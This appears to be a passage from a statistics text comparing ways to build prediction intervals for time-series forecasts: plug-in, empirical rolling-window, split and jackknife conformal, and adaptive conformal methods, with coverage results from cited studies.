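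The plug-in interval can still do well in practice. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026) tested intervals for up to 12 months ahead on more than 3,000 monthly sales series, with automatically selected ARIMA models. Averaged over all series and horizons, the plug-in intervals' coverage met the 90% target, but it could have been low for some series or horizons. Needless differencing may also have raised coverage, because it makes intervals too wide at long horizons.

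### Empirical intervals

A forecaster can measure how far off past forecasts would have been instead of adding up the sources of error. Williams and Goodman proposed such empirical intervals in 1971 and tried them on numbers of business telephone lines. In Lee and Scholtes's version, the forecaster fits the model to the first w observations, forecasts h steps ahead and records the error. The forecaster then moves the window forward one date at a time, repeating these steps to the end of the series. For an 80% interval, the forecaster adds the 10% and 90% quantiles of the recorded errors to the current forecast. Alternatively, the forecaster can use the mean and standard deviation of the errors with a multiple from the normal distribution.

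The recorded errors include the innovation part, the estimation part and any error from a wrong model, with no need to separate them. If the forecasts tend to be too low, the errors are positive on average and the interval moves up.

This method works in long series only if the data are stationary and the influence of the past fades. It can work even if the errors are correlated with one another and the model is wrong. The window must have a fixed length, because a growing window would mix errors from poor early estimates with errors from better later ones. The current forecast also uses only the last w observations, so it is somewhat less precise.

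With 120 observations and a window of 30, there are 90 recorded errors at one step and 81 at ten steps. For the forecasts that were 1 too high, the normal version's one-step coverage was 79.3%, compared with 59.5% for the plug-in interval. For the random walk model fitted to a stationary series, its ten-step coverage was 76.8% instead of 91.6%. But when the AR(1) model was correct, its ten-step coverage was 73.6%, no better than the plug-in interval's 74.0%. One likely reason is that the 81 ten-step errors overlap. Lee and Scholtes recommend at least 120 observations for horizons of up to ten steps, which excludes the shorter series that most need a correction.

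They also tested the method on nine monthly exchange rates adjusted for inflation, because economists disagree about whether such series have a unit root. For one-step forecasts at a nominal 80%, the AR(1) plug-in interval covered 76% to 83% of outcomes and the normal empirical interval covered 78% to 84%. At longer horizons, the plug-in interval's coverage depended heavily on whether the model was an AR(1) or a random walk, while the empirical interval's did not. However, the empirical interval's width does not depend on the last observation, so it does not allow for the larger estimation error after an extreme value.

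### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also uses past errors, but adds a coverage guarantee for finite samples. *pintervals* (Randahl, Hjort and Williams, 2026) explains the reasoning. In the split version, the forecaster fits the model to one part of the data and records its absolute errors on the rest, called the calibration set. The guarantee requires the calibration errors and the next error to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. With nine calibration errors, the next error is then the largest of the ten with probability 1/10. The forecast plus or minus the largest calibration error therefore has 90% coverage, whatever the model.

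A finite 90% interval requires at least nine calibration errors, and a finite 95% interval at least 19. With so few errors, the interval's width is unreliable. If nine calibration errors are independent, the 90% interval's coverage given the data has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points and is below 80% in 13% of samples. With 99 independent errors, the standard deviation is 3 points.

Because the calibration errors come from estimated coefficients, they include the effect of the actual error in φ̂, averaged over many starting values. However, setting aside data for calibration leaves fewer observations for fitting. In the worked series, fitting on 20 observations instead of all 30 raises the estimation part at ten steps from 27% to about 41% of the innovation variance.

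Time series are generally not exchangeable, because neighbouring values depend on each other. *Predictive inference for time series* (Barber and Pananjady, 2025) explains why the split method often works anyway. For a stationary series whose dependence fades, the paper proves that the loss of coverage is at most roughly the length of the dependence divided by the number of calibration errors. The result covers autoregressive forecasts, with an added allowance for the number of lags.

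This guarantee is weak in short series. With one lag, 50 calibration errors and dependence that disappears after ten steps, the bound allows the coverage of a 90% interval to fall 30 percentage points short. The actual shortfall is usually much smaller, because the bound has to hold for the worst series of this kind.

To avoid splitting the data, a forecaster can use the jackknife, which means leaving out one date at a time, refitting the model and recording the error on that date. *Leave a Window Out* (Jiang, Barber and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method can have very low coverage in time series. The omitted value is too easy to predict because the next observation contains information about the omitted date's innovation, which a real forecast would not have. The problem should be small for an AR(1), whose coefficient barely changes when one date is missing, but larger for flexible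 models.

Their remedy also leaves out a window of observations after each omitted date. In tests with 100 to 300 observations, its coverage was generally close to 90%, and its intervals were often shorter than the split method's. But with a window of five, their theoretical bound guarantees a coverage loss of at most five percentage points only if the series has over 90,000 observations, even if its other terms are zero.

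Other conformal methods model the dependence or adapt to it. EnbPI averages forecasts from many resampled fits and uses errors on dates that those fits left out. SPCI predicts the range of the next error from recent errors. Both fell short of 90% coverage in Sabashvili's tests. *pyconformal* (2026), a paper presenting a conformal prediction package, reports coverage of 89% for EnbPI and 85% for SPCI on artificial data with strongly autocorrelated errors. It also notes that conformal methods for time series have no finite-sample guarantee under dependence.

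The best method in Sabashvili's tests was a split method that collects errors separately for each horizon. It had better Winkler scores than the plug-in interval, although both reached the coverage target. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) instead combines the errors at all horizons into one score, so the forecaster can make a joint statement about the whole path.

Adaptive conformal inference, which is designed for processes that change, widens the next interval after a miss and narrows it slightly after a success, so average coverage approaches the target in the long run. It needs a steady supply of new outcomes, but with annual data and a 90% target, a forecaster would expect only one miss per decade.
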